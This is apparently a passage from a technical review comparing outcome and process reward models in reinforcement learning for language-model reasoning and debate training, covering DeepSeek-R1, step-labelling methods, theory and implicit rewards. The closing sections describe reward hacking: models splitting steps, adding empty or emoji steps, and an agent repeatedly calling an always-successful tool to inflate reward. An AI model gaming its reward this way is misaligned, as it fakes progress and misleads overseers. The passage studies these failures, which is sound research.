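*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training at a much larger scale. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model. The researchers used no worked examples of reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were between the required tags, but not on the content of the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy with one attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent.

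DeepSeek gave several reasons for avoiding PRMs:

- In large-scale reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit neural reward models, whether these scored steps or outcomes.
- Keeping a reward model up to date means retraining it, which takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole process.
- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how R1 developed, lists these among the reasons why DeepSeek abandoned an early attempt to use PRMs.

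A PRM might also have suppressed habits that R1-Zero developed without being shown examples. The model's solutions grew longer, and it began to stop, reconsider and try other approaches. PRMs trained to mark every step after a mistake as wrong would discourage it from reconsidering.

Only the difficulty of defining and judging steps is specific to step rewards. Reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining are equally objections to an ORM, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of model for reasoning tasks. Zheng and colleagues also rate outcome rewards as harder to exploit than step rewards, but they attribute this to checking against a known truth. DeepSeek's choice is therefore better evidence for preferring reliable checking to learned grading than for giving feedback at the end rather than along the way.

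Developers want debate for questions that have no answer checker, and the judge is normally a model. A single verdict at the end of a debate therefore has much the same weakness as the neural reward models that DeepSeek avoided. Debate turns have obvious boundaries, which mostly solves the problem of defining a step, but telling whether a turn is correct is still a problem.

R1 also had a training stage that looks more like debate training. DeepSeek had no answer checker for helpfulness and harmlessness on general questions, so it used learned reward models. It used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary that the user reads, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it.

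Other researchers turned to answer checking after trying PRMs. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that training on PRM scores alone led to reward hacking, and proposed adding checkable rewards for the final answer. Whether this works depends on the balance between step rewards and final-answer rewards. When the researchers doubled the step rewards in one run, it collapsed at training step 365, and both rewards and accuracy fell sharply.

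DeepSeek didn't report a version of R1 trained at full scale with a good PRM, so nobody knows how much better or worse it would have been. The journal version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), credits R1's success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, and plays down the need for large-scale human annotation.

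Academic work from 2026 still treats final-answer rewards as the norm. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, write that few developers have adopted learned process reward models for reinforcement learning, because of the cost of labels and the risk of reward hacking. Palandye and colleagues describe step rewards as underexplored in training with checkable answers. Neither paper documents how the large laboratories train their current models.

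### When final results are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from final results needs only moderately more data than learning from step rewards. Under those conditions, their result refutes the usual theoretical argument for step rewards, which is that a single number at the end of a long solution contains too little information.

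Their main theorem concerns a fixed collection of n recorded attempts at a task, each with H steps. Each step earns some true reward, but the record contains only the total. The learner looks for a step-reward function r̂ whose values add up, as closely as possible, to the recorded totals, and then uses r̂ as though someone had labelled every step. The theorem limits how far r̂ can misjudge a new policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

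> |J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √( C(π) × log(|R| / δ) / n )

J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, and J_r̂(π) is the total that r̂ predicts. |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. C(π) measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a given state to how often the recorded policy took it there.

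The theorem matters because researchers had expected to need coverage of whole attempts, which is far harder to get. Suppose a task consists of ten separate choices between left and right, and the recorded policy chose at random. A new policy that always goes left takes each action at most twice as often as the recorded policy, so C(π) is 2, but the full sequence of ten lefts is 1,024 times as common under the new policy. With thirty choices, C(π) is still 2, while the ratio for full sequences exceeds a billion.

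The proof shows that mistakes in r̂ can't cancel out in every total. If r̂ overrated step 3 and underrated step 7 but still predicted every total correctly, it would mislead a policy that took step 3 without step 7. Many attempts pass through the same state, so the data contain different beginnings combined with different endings. Errors that cancel in one combination show up in another, so r̂ can fit the totals well only without these errors.

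The argument is weakest for language models, because the state in a text is usually everything written so far. Once two solutions differ by a word, they never return to the same state, and the last state contains the entire solution. Coverage of single steps is then about as demanding as coverage of whole solutions, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss learning from preferences token by token. A debate transcript has the same structure. The theorem also applies only to data collected in advance, and Jia and colleagues leave open how to extend it to methods that generate new attempts during training, as GRPO does.

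The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, so step labels and final results reflect the same goal. Human graders who fail the solution with the crossed-out sixes are pursuing a different goal, because its answer earns full marks. Outcome data would not teach a model to prefer the sound solution if both always reach 25. Where step feedback adds a new standard, such as grading debate turns for honesty regardless of who won, the theorem gives no reason to think that verdicts could replace it.

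### Which step score preserves the goal?

Jia and colleagues also study step rewards that developers build from final results by sampling rollouts from each step. Developers can reward a step by the chance of success after it, or by its advantage, which is the change in that chance. Only the advantage is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The proof for the advantage rests on an identity. Let μ be the policy that writes the rollouts and π any other policy. Then

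> J(π) − J(μ) = the average total of μ's advantages over the steps that π takes

J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the policy that collects the most advantage also succeeds most often. This holds for any μ, even a poor one, provided the estimates of its advantages are accurate. The table of changes in the introduction's tank debate followed the same arithmetic.

Rewarding the chance of success itself can go wrong. In a made-up case, a model always uses a familiar method that works 60 percent of the time, whatever step the model takes next. It neglects a second method because it usually gets the next step wrong and succeeds only 10 percent of the time, even though one available next step would guarantee success.

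| Method | Chance after choosing it | Chance after the best next step | Sum of chances | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Neglected | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.4 |

A model rewarded with the sum of chances keeps using the familiar method and fails 40 percent of the time, while a model rewarded with advantages learns the neglected method and always succeeds. The sum of chances rewards the model at every step for being in a promising position, however the attempt ends. Jia and colleagues prove that on some tasks, a model trained this way loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

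Math-Shepherd's step scores estimate the chance of success, and they still improved training, so the failure can happen but isn't inevitable. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, doesn't fully fix the problem, because it subtracts the same number from every step, whereas an advantage subtracts the chance of success at that point in the solution.

### The process reward inside group comparisons

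Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO with outcome rewards already does a form of step grading. Suppose three of six sampled solutions begin with the same sentence and then diverge. GRPO gives that sentence three advantages, one for each final result. Because the words are identical, the three updates act on the same probabilities and combine into the update that the average result would have produced. The three solutions therefore serve as rollouts from the end of the shared sentence, and their average result determines its score.

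The paper proves that the two descriptions are exactly equivalent if the training objective weights all tokens in the group equally and the model makes one update per batch, both of which are common in practice. Sullivan and Koller also examined how often solutions share a beginning when a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on mathematics. They found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups with six solutions per question, and in all 1,100 groups with 36. A few shared opening words count as overlap, so these figures overstate how much of the reasoning receives its own score. The overlap grew during training as the model's solutions became more alike.

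This equivalence explains how final results can assign credit without anyone grading the steps, and why the simple method from the introduction is less crude than it appears. It doesn't add any information to the outcome reward, because after solutions diverge, every token still gets only the result of its own solution. In debate training, the same arithmetic would apply if a developer sampled several critiques and rebuttals of one proposal within a group. Training would in effect score the proposal by its average verdict, without a separate score for that turn.

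Crediting a beginning by its average result lowers the probability of one that usually ends badly, even if it also leads to the best solution in the group. The penalty is multiplied by the number of solutions that share the beginning. Sullivan and Koller tested this with a toy task in which a small model chose left or right four times. One path earned the top reward, and the paths that started the same way earned negative rewards. In one version, a model trained with standard GRPO never took the best path near the end of training, although it had found it earlier. When the researchers divided each token's contribution by the number of solutions sharing that beginning, the model took the best path 75 percent of the time.

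The correction helped less on real mathematics problems. It beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models and five tests. For the better model, average accuracy rose from 48.4 to 55.8 percent in one setting and from 53.9 to 57.4 percent in another. Some of the tests have few problems, so the individual comparisons are noisy. But they suggest that part of the gap between outcome and step rewards comes from how algorithms use final results, which fits the conclusion Jia and colleagues drew from their theory.

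### Programs that must pass their tests

Code suits outcome rewards because a computer can run a program against a set of tests. DeepSeek trained R1 this way on competition problems, without grading the reasoning or individual lines of code. R1-Zero solved 50.0 percent of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The finished R1, which went through several more stages of training, solved 65.9 percent.

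Tests teach the model nothing when a problem is so hard that every program in a group fails, because all the rewards are zero and no program is better than average. Partial credit for a program that starts well would help. Dai and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a PRM that scored code line by line during reinforcement learning, and reported higher pass rates than with tests alone. Their work predates R1 and the wider move to checkable rewards.

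*Posterior-GRPO*, a method from 2025, also rewards intermediate reasoning, but only when the finished program passes its tests. If passing is worth 1 point and good reasoning up to 1 more, a program that fails its tests scores 0 however good the reasoning was, whereas adding the two rewards would give it up to 1 point.

| Program | Reasoning score | Rewards added | Reasoning counted only after a pass |
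|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Passes | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Passes | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If the reward for reasoning is added to the reward for passing, a failing program with impressive reasoning earns almost as much as a working one with poor reasoning, so a model can earn reward by learning to impress the grader without solving anything. If the reasoning counts only when the program passes, it can only affect how working programs rank against each other. In the tank example, where both solutions reach 25, this second rule would still favour the one that reduces the fraction properly.

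The condition provides this protection, but it also removes the reasoning reward on problems where every attempt fails, which is where Dai and colleagues wanted the reward to help. The protection is also only as reliable as the tests. A debate could use the same rule by counting turn scores only for the side that wins, but a debater who misled the judge would then receive the turn scores as well as the win.

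## How are step labels made, and what do they measure?

Developers get step labels from people, from grader models, and from rollouts, in which a model continues an unfinished solution to see whether it reaches the right answer. People and grader models judge whether a step is correct. A rollout label estimates how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from that step, so a wrong step can get a good label. Researchers call graders trained on either kind of label process reward models (PRMs), which makes their results easy to misread.

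### Human graders

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A mistake counted as major if the step contained incorrect information, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing that step. Every step from that mistake onwards counted as incorrect, so an annotator made only one decision per solution. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

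The researchers spent this effort on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. They had a fifth of the solutions graded twice to see how often annotators agreed. They then removed about 20 percent of the data, which came from annotators who agreed too rarely with the others or from problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous.

Annotators can reasonably disagree about a step's label even when the labels are carefully defined. In the tank solution, the line that crosses out the sixes relies on a false rule, but its conclusion, 16/64 = 1/4, is true, and the solution can still reach 25 without undoing anything. One annotator could fail the line because of the rule, and another could pass it because of the result.

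Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, in a dataset called PRM800K. Their graders saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. Each grader first labelled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time. The researchers mixed further test questions into the later work to catch graders whose quality had slipped. The full dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Without the quality checks and the tasks that graders couldn't complete, it has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

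According to the labelling instructions, a neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also had to move the solution forward, and every other step was negative. The labels measure progress as well as correctness. When the researchers used the PRM to choose among solutions, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which ignores the judgement about progress. Anyone grading debate turns would also have to decide whether to count a true but irrelevant turn as positive.

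In an early phase, which produced about 5 percent of the data, graders labelled several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. The solution then continued from a positive step picked at random, or from a neutral one if there were no positive ones. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of sensible steps that led nowhere, or needed constant correction. These problems help explain why graders stopped at the first negative step when they read complete solutions in the later phase.

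Under this first-error rule, labeling steps also takes little more work than judging a whole solution, since a person without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. The rule suits a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous ones, but not a debate, where a sound rebuttal can follow a false critique.

Lightman and colleagues also saved labour by choosing which solutions to label. They showed graders mostly convincing wrong solutions, which the current PRM scored highly but whose answers didn't match the key. The PRM must be mistaken about at least one step in such a solution, so labelling it is more informative than labelling an obviously wrong one.

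"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimated how much labelling could be saved by choosing solutions selectively, using a simulation in which its large PRM stood in for the human graders. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80 percent were the wrong ones it rated most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. Choosing solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as many labels. Retraining the small PRM as labels came in made the process unstable and brought no further improvement. The method also needs an answer key to identify the wrong solutions, so it wouldn't directly reduce the labelling needed for debates about questions with no known answer.

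### Models as graders

Asking a model whether each step is correct avoids paying people to label the steps. Rahman and colleagues did this without giving the model any correct answers. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked every solution 16 times, marking each step correct or incorrect, and the majority vote became the step's label. The researchers also needed a written check for a generative grader to imitate, so they picked one at random from those that matched the majority on every step.

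To test these labels, the researchers graded 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority vote matched their grades on 89 percent of steps, compared with 76 percent for a single check.

The improvement is large, but smaller than independent errors would produce. If each check had a 76 percent chance of being right on every step, independently of the others, a vote among 16 would be right almost 99 percent of the time. The model probably repeats some mistakes across checks, and voting can't remove those. A debater in training could learn to rely on these mistakes because they are predictable.

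PRMs trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. PRMs trained on labels from a model that could see the correct answer scored 66.4, and those trained on labels from a single check without the answer scored 63.9. Seeing the answer helped, but Rahman and colleagues found that it also biased the grader, which passed flawed steps when the final answer was right and failed sound steps when it was wrong. Lightman and colleagues gave their human graders the final answers too, so the same bias may have affected them.

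The method worked even when the grader was no stronger than the writer. When both had 14 billion parameters, majority labels gave a score of 65.1, compared with 61.8 for single checks. This is encouraging for tasks where no stronger model exists, although checking a line of mathematics is probably easier than checking a turn written to persuade.

In programming, some step labels can be made automatically. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes PRLCoder, a system that labels individual lines of code by compiling the program and running tests. Debate has no comparable automatic check for most of the questions developers want to use it on.

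### Rollouts from an unfinished solution

Rollouts replace the judgement of a step with an experiment. In the Math-Shepherd method, a model called the completer takes a solution up to step i and finishes it N times. A program compares the resulting answers, a₁ to a_N, with the reference answer a*. The label for the step is then one of the following:

> hard label = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise

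> soft label = (number of answers aⱼ that equal a*) / N

If two of eight rollouts from a step reach the right answer, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.25. Using eight rollouts per step, the researchers labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without any human grading. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because these fit easily into ordinary language-model training.

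Some of the labels were compared with human grades for 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels were 86 percent accurate, but more rollouts made them less accurate.

If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10 percent of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, so the wrong step passes 57 percent of the time. A correct step can also be labeled wrong if the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5 percent of the time from there.

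| Rollouts per step | Wrong step passes (10% recovery) | Correct step fails (5% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |

More rollouts make it less likely that a correct step fails and more likely that a wrong step passes. On easy problems like those in GSM8K, completers often recover from mistakes, so extra rollouts mostly do harm. Soft labels avoid this problem, because more rollouts only make the estimate more precise. But in this example soft labels would rank the wrong step higher, with an average of 0.10 compared with 0.05 for the correct step.

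Rollouts also take a lot of computation, although they cost less than human labelers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 completions. An ORM needs only the original solution and its answer. In the paper's experiments, making step labels this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

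*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which labels steps with fewer rollouts. Since graders need only the first mistake, OmegaPRM looks for it by binary search, starting with rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any rollout succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half.

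Suppose the first mistake in a ten-step solution is at step 7:

| Rollouts start after | Result | First mistake must be in |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | Some succeed | Steps 6 to 10 |
| Step 8 | All fail | Steps 6 to 8 |
| Step 7 | All fail | Steps 6 to 7 |
| Step 6 | Some succeed | Step 7 |

Four checks with eight rollouts each take 32 completions instead of 80. For M steps and k rollouts per check, the number of completions grows with k × log M instead of k × M, so the reduction is greatest for long solutions.

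The search is reliable only if the rollouts are. If the completer recovers 10 percent of the time after step 7 and after step 8, each of the two checks that should fail does so 43 percent of the time. Both fail only 19 percent of the time (0.43 × 0.43), and otherwise the search ends at the wrong step. Checking every step would label step 7 correctly 43 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues reduced this noise by leaving out questions that were too easy or too hard for their model.

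Combining binary search with a tree of stored rollouts produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from checking every step on the same computing budget. Binary search alone can't account for this 75-fold difference, since it reduces the work by a factor of only 2.5 for a ten-step solution and 4 for a sixteen-step one. Most of the difference must come from storing every rollout in the tree and using failed ones as new solutions to search. Many of the resulting examples share a question and an opening, so they probably don't contain 75 times as much information.

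The method also favours informative mistakes, much as Lightman and colleagues did with convincing wrong solutions. It gives each stored rollout a priority:

> priority = 0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length / 500)

Here c is the share of rollouts that succeeded from the same starting point, and length is the number of tokens. A failed 500-token rollout scores 0.84 if 90 percent of the others from that point succeeded, but only 0.48 if 10 percent did. The search therefore concentrates on mistakes the model could easily have avoided. A separate bonus directs it towards parts of the tree it has visited less often.

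These methods still require a question with a known answer, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. In a debate, the judge's verdict would have to replace the reference answer, so a rollout label would measure a turn's chance of leading to a win.

### Correct steps and promising steps

In the tank solution, nearly all rollouts that start after the crossed-out sixes would reach 25, so that line would get a hard label of 1 and a soft label close to 1. A human grader following a strict standard would fail the line. More rollouts wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because rollouts measure how often the solution reaches the right answer from that line, while the grader judges whether the line itself is valid.

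A rollout label also depends on which model writes the rollouts. A strong completer can reach the correct answer from a step where a weak one fails, so the same step can get different labels even though its correctness hasn't changed. In the Math-Shepherd tests, larger completers produced labels closer to the human ones, and completers that hadn't seen the test questions in training did noticeably worse.

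Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRMs trained on labels from rollouts, a grader model or people. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on choosing among eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics and science tests.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Right answer chosen |
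|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Grader model, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, even though there were the fewest of them. For choosing answers, the last three rows rank in the reverse order, but the differences are small. Majority vote scored 66.2 percent, higher than all four PRMs.

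The cleanest comparison is between the two middle rows, which differ only in labelling method. In the last row, the solutions labelled by humans also came from a different model. ProcessBench relies on human experts to judge which step is wrong, so it measures the same thing as the human labels, which differs from what the rollout labels measure. A low score on it therefore doesn't mean a PRM is bad at predicting success.

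The researchers attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which became more common as the problems got harder. A test that checks only the answer penalizes a PRM for rejecting such a solution and rewards it for missing the fault.

Tests on ProcessBench confirmed that rollout labels cause PRMs to miss wrong steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. On 94 such solutions to MATH problems, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the wrong step in 9.6 percent, and one trained on human labels found it in 50.0 percent. On 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, the figures were 1.2 and 28.2 percent. Across both sets, even the PRM trained on human labels missed most of the wrong steps.

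This also explains why earlier studies ranked the labels differently. Math-Shepherd and Luo et al. both found that their rollout labels beat PRM800K, but they judged PRMs by the answers those PRMs chose. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues for another test, based on how well a model learns when the PRM supplies its rewards. Anyone evaluating turn scores for debate will also have to choose a test, because a score that predicts verdicts well may be poor at spotting false statements.

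The right way to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them gives a reasonable result. If each score is the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked best for PRMs trained on labels from people or a grader model.

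Some of the disagreement over hard and soft labels may have the same cause. Math-Shepherd found little difference between the two. Luo and colleagues found soft labels better, with 70.1 percent of steps classified correctly compared with 63.3 percent for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues also saw little difference at first, but hard labels became clearly better when they kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the grader model agreed on where the mistake was.

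This is probably because the filter removes many of the wrong steps that were labelled correct because of a lucky rollout. The remaining hard labels are closer to judgements of correctness, whereas soft labels still give a correct step a lower score just because the problem is difficult. The filter discarded about 60 percent of the data, yet the resulting PRM found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the grader model's labels. For developers who can't afford human labels, combining the two automatic methods therefore looks better than relying on rollouts alone.

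### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step should earn reward for making success more likely rather than for being correct, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the right answer. Their reward is the step's advantage, which is the change it makes in the chance of success, as described in the previous section. Their new idea is to measure this change with a second model, called the prover.

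The prover is necessary because the writer's own advantages add nothing in theory. Let Q(s, a) be the writer's chance of success after taking step a from position s, and V(s) its chance before the step. Adding α times the writer's own advantage to the outcome reward gives

> Q(s, a) + α × (Q(s, a) − V(s)) = (1 + α) × Q(s, a) − α × V(s)

The last term is the same for every step the writer could take from that position, so it doesn't affect which step training favours. The rest is the ordinary outcome reward multiplied by a constant. Exact step scores of this kind would therefore push the writer in the same direction as rewarding the final answer alone. They could still reduce noise in practice, but standard training algorithms already compute advantages to do this.

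A prover can add information if it separates good steps from bad ones more clearly than the writer does. It needn't be a different network. Setlur and colleagues considered a prover that makes K attempts with the writer's own model and keeps a correct one if there is any. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the writer succeeds 20 percent of the time after a good step and 5 percent of the time after a bad one:

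| Attempts (K) | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 points |
| 16 | 97% | 56% | 41 points |
| 64 | 100% | 96% | 4 points |

A moderately strong prover is best at separating a useful step from a useless one. A very strong prover succeeds from either, so the useful step gets little more credit. For example, if the writer only restates the question, a very strong prover's chance of success stays high and the step appears harmless. A very weak prover cannot separate the steps because it fails whatever the writer has done. A prover somewhat weaker than the writer can still help, as long as its successes and failures distinguish the writer's steps and broadly agree with the writer's own successes and failures.

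The researchers trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress from recorded rollouts, so that they would not have to run the prover throughout training. They reported accuracy gains of more than six points over an ORM in reinforcement learning, compared with the one or two points they attribute to earlier automated PRMs.

Progress rewards fix one defect of rollout labels by not crediting a step for a good position that earlier steps created, but they still don't measure correctness. Crossing out the sixes leaves a capable prover about as likely to answer 25 as before, so that step would earn roughly zero instead of a penalty. In a debate, a misleading turn that improved the chance of winning would count as progress.

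### Step rewards learned from final answers

It is also possible to get step scores without step labels or rollouts. Yuan and colleagues train an ordinary ORM on final answers, but build it so that its score for a solution splits into a score for each token. The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of a fixed reference model, π_ref. For a whole solution y, the reward is

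> r(y) = β × log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

where β is a constant that sets the scale. Training raises r(y) for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The score of a step is therefore the sum of the scores of its tokens, and nobody has to label it. Researchers call this an implicit reward.

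Take a version of the tank question with 26 litres of water. A model crosses out the sixes in 26/64, gets 2/4 and answers 50 percent, which is wrong. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the reward model might score the solution like this:

| Line | Probability compared with the reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The full part is 26/64 | 2 times as high | +0.69 |
| 2. Cross out the sixes to get 2/4 | 0.1 times as high | −2.30 |
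| 3. Answer: 50 percent | Unchanged | 0 |
| Whole solution | 0.2 times as high | −1.61 |

A total of −1.61 corresponds to a 17 percent chance that the answer is right, and most of the blame falls on the line that contains the error. But training only constrains the total. If lines 1 and 2 swapped scores, the total would fit the solution's label equally well, even though most of the blame would fall on a line with no error. The model can learn which scoring is better only from other solutions that have similar lines and different results.

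Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step t has a precise meaning:

> total up to step t = β × log( average of exp( r(y) / β ) over the reference model's continuations )

This is a kind of average reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. It lies between the plain average, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. The model thus seems to provide the result of infinitely many rollouts without having to run them.

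The guarantee is limited, because the identity follows from the rules of probability and holds for any two language models, even badly trained ones. The r(y) inside the average is the reward model's score for each finished solution, which may not match whether the answer is right. The step scores are therefore only as reliable as these solution scores, including those for solutions unlike any in the training data.

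In experiments on choosing among MATH solutions, the implicit model still did better than the researchers' version of Math-Shepherd while using a small fraction of the resources. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to its training did not improve it further. Zheng and colleagues list several other methods that avoid explicit step labels, including one that derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

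Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned this into a training method called PRIME. They wanted a reward model that could keep up with the writer, since a fixed one becomes easier to exploit as the writer changes. Retraining an ordinary PRM would require new step labels each time, whereas an implicit one needs only new final answers. Each round of PRIME works as follows:

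1. The writer produces several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the final answers.
2. The reward model scores every token of these solutions.
3. The reward model trains on the new solutions and their marks.
4. The method calculates one advantage from the token scores and another from the final results, adds them together, and uses the sum to update the writer.

The researchers reported a 6.9 percent improvement over outcome rewards alone on difficult mathematics problems, and found that updating the reward model during training was essential. They also gave a reason for avoiding correctness labels. A wrong step can help a solution by ruling out an approach, so it isn't obvious that training should punish it.

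Better training results don't show that the token scores identify mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter implicit PRMs on ProcessBench, and the models scored about 31, far below the 56.5 achieved by training on human labels. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the problem of the swapped lines. Because training constrains only the total of the token scores, the model can assign credit to formatting or other features that happen to accompany right answers.

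They instead train a model to score every partial solution, using the final result as the target each time. The score for a step is then the difference between the scores before and after it. In a test with a 600-million-parameter model, this raised the ProcessBench score from 25.4 to 39.1. Uesato and colleagues used much the same target in 2022, when they trained their ORM to predict the final result after every step. This target makes the scores better estimates of success, but any improvement in finding wrong steps depends on how often those steps lead to wrong answers.

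PRIME also requires outcomes that are simply right or wrong, according to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025). A debate judge's verdict is often a degree of confidence or a share of votes. The method in that paper learns from pairs of attempts, one better than the other, so it could use these verdicts by comparing debates on the same question. It would then split the credit for the better verdict among the debater's turns, even if the debater had earned it with a misleading argument.

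## How do models exploit step rewards?

Training on step rewards usually goes wrong because a model can raise its score without reasoning any better. It can change how many steps it writes, or write steps too empty to contain a mistake. Researchers have seen this with several graders and reward formulas, mostly in mathematics. Most of the known cases have fixes, but these tend to discard some of the information that made step scores attractive. Rewards for final results can also be exploited, though fewer of those exploits depend on the number of steps.

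### Splitting and merging steps

Suppose the reward for a solution is the share of its steps that a grader marks correct. A solution with two correct steps out of five earns 0.40. If the model splits each correct step into three smaller ones, the grader passes six of nine steps and the reward rises to 0.67, even though the three wrong steps are unchanged and the reasoning is no better.

Rahman and colleagues saw this happen when they used a PRM to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. One of their rewards was

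> reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 if the PRM judges the final answer correct and 0 if not. With a verdict of 0, the split in the example raises the reward from 0.16 to 0.27. That seems minor next to the 0.6 for a good verdict, but when every solution in a GRPO group fails, only the share of correct steps separates them, so the most finely divided solution can come out ahead.

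The number of steps and the reward rose together throughout training. On one problem, the model used 19 steps early on and 39 later, spreading simple additions over several steps. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four designs the researchers compared.

Another design, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect. It gave +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one, then divided by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while the only step in a one-step solution could earn 1. The model began to put its entire solution into a single step. The PRM still treated that step as several, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough for the full reward.

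A more careful design, selective advantage, based the reward on the verdict and used the step marks only to decide which steps received it. It did not penalize steps marked correct in a failed solution or reward steps marked wrong in a successful one. It had the best accuracy of the four designs, 44.0 percent on three competition-level tests, compared with 41.1 percent for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer under this design too. The PRM found few of the mistakes in very long solutions, so the step marks could correct little.

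### Empty steps

A model can also raise its reward by adding steps that do nothing. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward for the right answer plus a PRM score for every step. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9 percent to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data. With the answer reward alone, it rose to 30.6 percent.

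The model had learned to write long strings of very short steps. On a problem about finding the tenth term of a sequence, it began by writing, in separate steps, that it would understand the pattern, find the known numbers and establish a formula. The PRM scored each of these steps above 0.9. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total came to 146.42. A right answer was worth 5 points, so about 40 of the lowest-scoring steps earned as much as solving the problem.

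The PRM correctly gave the emoji a low score of 0.12. But any positive score adds to the total, so a useless step can increase the reward even when the PRM scores it low.

The same thing can happen without a PRM. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that makes slide presentations and received a bonus of 0.01 for each successful action. Its tool for reviewing slides always reported success, whereas the more productive tools sometimes failed, which lowered the reward. About halfway through a 1,000-step training run, the agent was only calling the review tool. Its average reward had climbed from about −1.0 to nearly 0, so the training curve looked healthy. *Learning to Present* also attributes the collapse to the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model, which would probably have slowed it.

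### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

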